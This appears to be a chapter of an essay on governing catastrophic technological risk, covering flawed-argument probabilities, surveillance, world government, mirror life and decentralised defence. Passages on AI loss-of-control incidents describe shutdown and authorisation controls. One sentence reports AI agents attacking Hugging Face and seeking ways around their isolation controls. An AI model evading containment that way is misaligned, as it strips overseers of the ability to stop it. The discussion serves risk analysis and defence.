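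Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or somebody may have made a slip in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

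P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The expert's figure is only P(X|A). As in Bostrom's example of the one-in-a-billion calculation, the second term can be much larger than the first.

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their test case, because some people feared that a new machine might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument of this kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed the chance of disaster is one in a million. Then

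P(X) = 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.9999 + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

The total is one in ten billion, and almost all of it comes from the second term. That is very small, but it is 10³⁰ times the expert's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰. Refining that figure to 10⁻⁶⁰ would barely change the total.

A second argument helps much more if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, and the two are independent, both fail only once in 100 million cases, and the risk falls to 10⁻¹⁴. But if there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake common to both, such as an error in a shared theory, the risk falls only to about 10⁻¹¹. Physicists had a second kind of argument about colliders. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and denser bodies such as white dwarf stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them.

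The formula's weakness is that someone has to guess two of its numbers. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, so P(X|¬A) may be tiny, and nobody has a large sample of similar arguments to estimate P(¬A) from. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint by noting that probabilities in risk management are often rough and contested, and that people must use them anyway when doing nothing is also a choice. That is fair, but a critic who is free to pick both numbers can make any experiment look reckless. The formula is most useful for showing researchers which question to work on. Once the calculated risk is far below the chance that the argument is flawed, they learn more by looking for flaws than by making the calculation more precise.

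### Lowering the ceiling with resilience

Containment, tests and calculations all deal with a danger before it gets loose. A society can also arrange things so that a failure does less damage once it starts. This resilience, which Wildavsky favoured, can lower the damage ceiling and may in some cases make an unrecoverable harm recoverable.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this idea to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. He divides such incidents into those in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those in which it would be "impossible", which is close to the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable harm. Response plans are useless in the impossible cases, so he wants engineers to find out what would make regaining control impossible and remove it in advance. For example, robots could have hardware that stops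 them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown switch that no intruder could disable over a network. These measures are meant to ensure that people could still stop an AI system after it escaped, though they would not prevent the escape.

He also wants societies to become better able to survive their own response. Stopping a widespread AI system might require shutting down data centres, networks or even electricity, which could cut off food and medical care for huge numbers of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would kill ten million people and that the incident, if real, would kill a billion. To minimise expected deaths, leaders should order the shutdown once they think there is more than a 1% chance that the incident is real. If stores of food and medicine cut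 the shutdown's deaths to one million, leaders could act at 0.1%, when they had much less evidence and probably more time. The drawback is that they would also order more shutdowns for false alarms.

Nobody has tried this proposed framework. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it does not fully address international coordination, without which a system spread across several countries would be very hard to stop. His examples also assume that systems secure today would remain secure against a superintelligent AI, and much of his argument depends on that assumption. The case for food reserves and backup power is stronger because they would also help after a nuclear war or a pandemic, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

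### What changes when somebody wants the disaster

Morone and Woodhouse did not study deliberate harm, although they thought military technology almost surely had greater potential for catastrophe. Several of their steps work much less well against an attacker.

Containment restrains only people who accept it. The NIH could withhold money from a university that ignored its guidelines, but it could not restrain a terrorist group this way because the group would not depend on NIH funding. Terrorists also would not choose a weakened laboratory strain such as K-12. The experiments on volunteers showed that K-12 soon dies in the human gut, but they are not evidence about a germ selected because it thrives there.

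Backups also lose much of their value against a saboteur. If two emergency pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in a million. That figure no longer applies if a saboteur can reach both pumps and disable them together. The "maximum credible accident" has the same weakness. Regulators excluded some failures, such as the bursting of the vessel that holds the reactor core, because they were so unlikely to happen by themselves. An attacker can look for an excluded failure to cause.

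For the same reason, Gruetzemacher proposes separate responses for accidents and for hostile AI systems. A runaway interaction between automated systems usually stops when somebody disconnects them, much as a halt in trading can stop a market crash, so an automatic circuit breaker may be enough. But a hostile system adapts, and it might hide copies of itself on people's devices, wait until the networks come back, and try again using what it learned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already shown that some AI systems will look for ways around the controls meant to isolate them.

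A harder problem is that some tests create the capability they are meant to study. The NIH's worst-case experiment carried a mild form of this risk. If it had gone badly, the investigators would have had a dangerous new organism and a method for making it. In 2011 two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The work showed which mutations health agencies should look for in wild birds, but it also showed that such a virus was possible and roughly how to make one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this type of research among the few cases in which experts have seriously discussed an existential risk from science itself. The US government suspended funding for such research in 2014 and resumed it under stricter review in 2017.

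A test of this kind is worth doing if its benefit outweighs the danger it adds. Suppose a flu strain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, and the knowledge from a test would cut that chance by a tenth. The test removes a risk of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the altered virus escapes or somebody copies it, the test adds twice as much risk as it removes. Nobody knows the real figures, and researchers who disagree about them can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Tightening the rules afterwards, as in step 6, cannot help once the instructions for making the virus are public.

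Defenders can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the target instead of the weapon. In 2016 and 2021, the US Department of Homeland Security released harmless gases and particles in the New York subway to see how far an airborne agent would travel. These tests help engineers decide where to put filters and when to stop the trains, without anyone having to make a pathogen. The detailed results could also help an attacker choose a station, so the department has good reason to keep them secret.

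## What preventive control costs, and how much of it the argument supports

The last premise of the argument for prevention is that preventive control would work and would cost less than the risk it removes. Such measures range from a supplier checking its customers to a world government, so the premise can be true of one and false of another. The table ranks five measures by how many people they bind:

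| Measure | Whom it binds | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a few materials or suppliers | Some companies and laboratories | Weapons that need something scarce | Common ingredients, careless suppliers |
| Licensing | One profession or trade | Unvetted or incompetent people | Licensed insiders, secret work |
| A ban on one line of research | One scientific field | An invention nobody has made yet | Secret programmes, dangers from other fields |
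| Universal surveillance | Everybody in a country | Plots by individuals and small groups | Other countries, the government itself |
| World government | Everybody | Arms races, countries that refuse to cooperate | Its own capture or decay |

The narrow measures impose little burden because few people notice them. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. But a control on suppliers works only if nearly all of them check their orders. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders.

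Licensing keeps out strangers but not insiders. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had worked with anthrax for years in a government laboratory. Bans have a similar weakness, because they mainly restrain those who intend to obey them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which the treaty had no inspectors to find. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that a ban on laser enrichment, a cheaper way to concentrate uranium, would stop companies that want to fuel power stations but probably not North Korea.

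### Bostrom's case for wider measures

Bostrom asks what would protect a society if all the narrow measures failed. He describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make governments cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. If they are one person in a million, a rate he thinks may be too low, there are about 8,000 of them.

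The threat of punishment does little to deter such people. Censorship helps only for a short time, because other scientists will rediscover whatever it hides. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, as in the "easy nukes" case.

Reducing the number of would-be destroyers also helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose that the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then matters only if the true requirement lies between the old number and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the chance of devastation falls by

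0.3 ÷ 6 = 5 percentage points

The remaining option is to catch people while they prepare. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this could involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

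The software would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If it identified all 8,000 would-be destroyers and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other people, it would still flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept imprisoning people at this ratio once a few great cities had been destroyed.

Missed plotters would be a bigger problem if one success could end civilization. A system that caught 99% of them would leave 80 free. If each of the 80 had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail is

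0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

To raise that to 99%, the police would have to catch 7,999 of the 8,000. This is more plausible for a plot that takes a team a year than for one that takes an afternoon in a kitchen.

### World government, and why waiting might be too late

Even perfect policing in one country cannot stop plotters in another. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, no country could be allowed to go without the necessary surveillance. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Domestic surveillance also cannot stop governments from attacking each other when striking first looks safe. He concludes that a general defence needs both preventive policing and some global authority that can compel governments to cooperate. That authority could be a world state, but his argument also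 allows for a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to adopt these measures after a specific danger appears, as people who dislike them might prefer. During the Cold War, both sides knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and eliminating most of the weapons would have saved over ten trillion dollars, but decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. The warning time for a biological discovery could be much shorter. A laboratory might publish a harmless-looking result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to use it for mass murder. A surveillance network takes years to build, so it would have to exist before the discovery.

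He considers building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on. As a safeguard, the system could require permission from several independent bodies and show officials only the information they need. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. This is possible, but a frightened government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

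The economist Robin Hanson took the opposite view about AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and thought money would do more good if it were spent later, when people knew more about the problem. The disagreement is partly about how dangers appear. Waiting makes sense if a technology's problems appear gradually and in public, but not if the first sign of danger is a recipe that anyone can download.

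Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of stronger control, roughly in proportion to its probability. He leaves open whether the urn contains one, says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his proposals, and does not judge whether, on balance, governments should adopt them.

### Objections to the cure

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that anyone looking for new benefits of strong government in the far future should also look for new harms. He also doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend. The post quotes Anders Sandberg's comparison of weapons' theoretical lethality, in which assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

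This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have been growing steadily deadlier. We can infer little from it about contagious weapons, for the same reason that we can infer little about them from the record of truck bombs. Hanson's more general worry was that "bad cases make bad law". Both sides can point to extreme, unlikely scenarios, and people have no reliable way to weigh a remote chance of disaster from too little government against one from too much.

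Tabarrok argues that a surveillance state might increase existential risk even if black balls exist. To stay in power, it would want nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself. It would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, including some that would protect people. And governments don't always solve problems they have the power to solve. Many could tax pollution at home but subsidise it instead, because the subsidies benefit organised groups while the harm is spread across everybody.

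Milan Ćirković, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, worries in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that control could produce more people who want to destroy civilization. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. A novel cannot show how common this reaction is, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy. But the reaction would matter even if it were rare. If harsh surveillance doubled the number of would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that caught 99% of them would miss 160 instead of 80.

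Ćirković would rather have researchers map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments could identify the dangerous branches beforehand and leave most people alone. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which parts of a car tend to fail and so doesn't need to monitor them all. He admits that critics may find the task too complex. A good map would also help an attacker, so somebody would have to decide who could read it.

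### Why a world tyranny might last

The most serious objection is that central control could itself cause an unrecoverable harm. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), explained why past totalitarian regimes may have been short-lived and why a future one might not be. Such a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders picks successors who believe in it. While free countries exist, a regime must let its future leaders study them to keep up, and what they see may undermine their faith. Under a world government, leaders would have no free countries to envy or fall behind. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solved the succession problem as the main technological one.

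In his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and at 0.1% if the number did not fall. He said these figures were guesses. On Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

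A world government could be a problem even if it did not begin as a tyranny. An essay from the Cato Institute points out that people harmed by its policies could not move abroad, and that voters would find it even harder to keep track of than a national government. Bostrom describes it as a single point of failure, since a bad regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worried that it might decay, forbid the settlement of space, or pursue bad values very competently.

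*Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the opposing view. The speaker argues that people who count only the harm governments do forget how bad it is to have none, and compares Stalin's Soviet Union favourably with Somalia. This argument supports having functioning states, which few critics of world government oppose. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy proposes a middle course that relies mainly on agreements among a few major powers. Its example is greenhouse gases, most of which come from a handful of economies. The same approach could restrain a weapon that only large states can build, but not one that a small group could make in any country.

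### Trading extinction against tyranny

Suppose that a worldwide system of control would reduce the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point, but raise the chance of a permanent tyranny by two. To compare the two effects, somebody has to decide how bad permanent tyranny is. If it is 0.3 times as bad as extinction, the system is worth

1 − (0.3 × 2) = 0.4 points

so the risk of tyranny cancels more than half of the benefit. The other assumptions matter as much. If the system worked only 60% as well as its designers hoped, it would gain nothing. The benefit also disappears if tyranny is half as bad as extinction. Under Bostrom's own maxipok rule, which treats every existential catastrophe as a failure, a tyranny that permanently ruined humanity's prospects would count the same as extinction, and the system would do a full point of net harm.

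None of this includes ordinary costs. In a world of eight billion people, 0.4 points of extinction risk corresponds to 32 million expected deaths. At $140 a person, the Panopticon would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or $110 trillion over the century:

$110 trillion ÷ 32 million ≈ $3.4 million per death avoided

American regulators value a life saved at over $10 million, so the expense alone would not rule out the system in a rich country, though poorer countries could save far more lives for less. The system's greater harms have no market price. People would lose their privacy, and the police would question and arrest many innocent people. Some people would stop saying or researching anything that might look suspicious.

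Counting future generations would increase the value of preventing extinction, but it would also increase the harm of a permanent tyranny, because those generations would live under it. So a very large future is not by itself a reason for preventive control.

By contrast, a narrow measure such as requiring companies to screen DNA orders adds almost nothing to a government's power over its citizens, so whatever protection it provides is nearly all gain. The premise that control does less harm than the risk it removes is therefore much easier to defend for the first three measures in the table than for the last two.

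### Mirror life

The clearest current example of prevention before any trial concerns mirror life, which does not exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins mostly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and mirror life would reverse both. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

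In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and several of the scientists had previously regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still thrive. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away.

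Staged testing would be of little use here, because the experiment that settled the question would also create the danger. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) states that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms does not apply, and that prevention is the only reliable defence. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises RAND's strategy, explains that rules which adapt to early warnings would offer little protection because few would be reliable. Rules made afterwards might come too late to contain the organism. RAND recommends openness, and cooperation with China in particular, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world and secrecy would make rivals suspicious.

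Much of the danger remains uncertain. KZ24's news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* says British scientific advisers thought a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Scientists can safely investigate some of this, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, much as chemists tested the theory of ozone loss one step at a time.

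So far the restraint has been mainly voluntary. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that Kate Adamala, the lead author of the 2024 warning, had been one of four lead researchers on a major American grant for work on mirror cells, and that the halt on that work has held. Scientists held follow-up meetings in Manchester, Paris and, on 28 September 2026, Singapore. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic.

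Governments have been slower. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out a policy response. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* later reported that mirror organisms had appeared in US government documents on dangerous biological research and that Presidents Trump and Xi had been due to discuss a ban in September, but it did not report an agreement.

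The opinion article in Mint lists five conditions as necessary for the voluntary halt. No commercial money depended on the work, the field was small enough to coordinate, and no government had staked its position on building the organism first. The researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. The list is plausible, but one case can't show that all five conditions were necessary. The halt has also had only an easy test, since nobody could have built the organism by now even without it.

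Banning mirror life may mean giving up more as the science advances. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror ribosome could be very useful for producing mirror medicines. It would also be a direct step towards a living mirror cell. A ban on mirror cells gives up little today, but extending it to mirror ribosomes would sacrifice some real benefits to widen the safety margin.

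### Defence without a central authority

Some writers accept that new technologies may be very dangerous but want to spread protection widely and avoid concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it "d/acc", short for "defensive" (or "decentralized") "acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as air filters, rapid vaccines, secure software and local sources of power. Unlike surveillance, these technologies give governments little new power over their citizens.

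In a standard epidemic model, a disease with R₀ = 2 infects about 80% of the population. If cleaner indoor air cut transmission by 40%, R₀ would fall to 1.2 and the disease would infect about 31%. A cut of 55% would lower R₀ to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out even if nobody identified the attacker. But air filters would not protect wild plants and animals, so they offer little protection against a mirror bacterium that spreads through soil.

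Tabarrok goes further and argues that faster technological progress in general would be safer, because protective inventions would arrive sooner. Suppose a weapon carries a 2% yearly chance of ending civilization until people have a defence against it. Cutting the wait from ten years to five reduces the total risk from about 18% to 10%. But faster progress could also help attackers. And even after a vaccine is invented, it has to reach billions of people, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

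Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and prefer resilience to policies that keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that such restrictions would be hard to enforce as the cost of building models fell, and would leave many users dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws. They would put more of the defences where an attack would have to take effect, for example by strengthening computer security or the screening of DNA orders. Their argument is strongest where harm is recoverable. It depends heavily on their expectation of gradual change, so someone who expects a sudden and irreversible failure has less reason to rely on resilience.

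Buterin himself allows for a central emergency shutdown. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested fitting powerful AI chips with hardware that would stop them unless international bodies approved their continued use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a rival while staying online. However, whoever controlled the approvals could still threaten to shut down everyone's chips.

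Mengesha argues that if institutions cannot coordinate a response or learn from a failure, they have to rely more and more on preventing every failure, which they cannot do. On this account, some of the apparent need for strict control results from earlier neglect of resilience. A country with no vaccine factories and no outbreak plan has to treat every pathogen release as a possible catastrophe, while a better prepared country could contain many of them. Resilience is also a public good, so companies and governments neglect it. Mengesha proposes that firms back their emergency plans with bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

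Prevention still matters, and Mengesha thinks it offers the most benefit for the effort when the risk is existential. Resilience can make some unrecoverable harms recoverable, so fewer cases need drastic control. It can't do this for a harm that would overwhelm every defence people know how to build.

### When nobody knows the ceiling

A government may not know whether the worst harm from a new technology is bounded. If it treats an unbounded harm as bounded, everybody may die. The opposite mistake deprives people of the technology's benefits and some of their freedom. For example, a permanent ban on recombinant DNA in 1975 would have prevented the production of human insulin in bacteria, which regulators approved in 1982.

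This comparison seems to favour caution whenever there is any doubt, but it leaves out the harm that control can do. Let p be the probability that the danger really is unbounded, and suppose that control has no benefit if it is bounded. Ignoring ordinary costs, control is worthwhile when

p × (cut in extinction risk) > (badness of tyranny) × (added risk of tyranny)

The worldwide system in the earlier example cut the risk of extinction by one point and added two points of tyranny, weighted at 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 60%. If a ban on one line of research also cuts the risk by one point but adds only 0.01 points of tyranny, it is worthwhile once p passes 0.3%. Ordinary costs raise both thresholds. A small suspicion can therefore justify a narrow ban, as with mirror bacteria, while universal control needs strong evidence that the danger is real and that nothing narrower would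 work.

Somebody still has to estimate p. Leaving it to each laboratory is risky because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose twenty laboratories each consider a truly catastrophic experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one of twenty agencies can veto an experiment. If each has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmless experiment as catastrophic, at least one will block it 64% of the time.

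A panel that votes does much better. If nine independent experts each have a 5% chance of error, a majority will be wrong in only about one in 30,000 cases. Real experts are less independent, since they read the same papers and may share the same mistaken theory. It helps to include people from different fields and to pay some of the experts to argue against the majority.

It would be safer if the panel that classifies a danger had no members who profit from the technology or run the controls that follow. Scientists understand their own field best, but many depend on its funding. Security agencies have secret information about attackers, but they may gain staff and powers if they call a danger unbounded. The panel should publish its reasons as far as it can without helping an attacker. A classification that justifies emergency powers should expire after a fixed period unless the panel renews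 it, so that officials who want to keep those powers have to present their evidence again.
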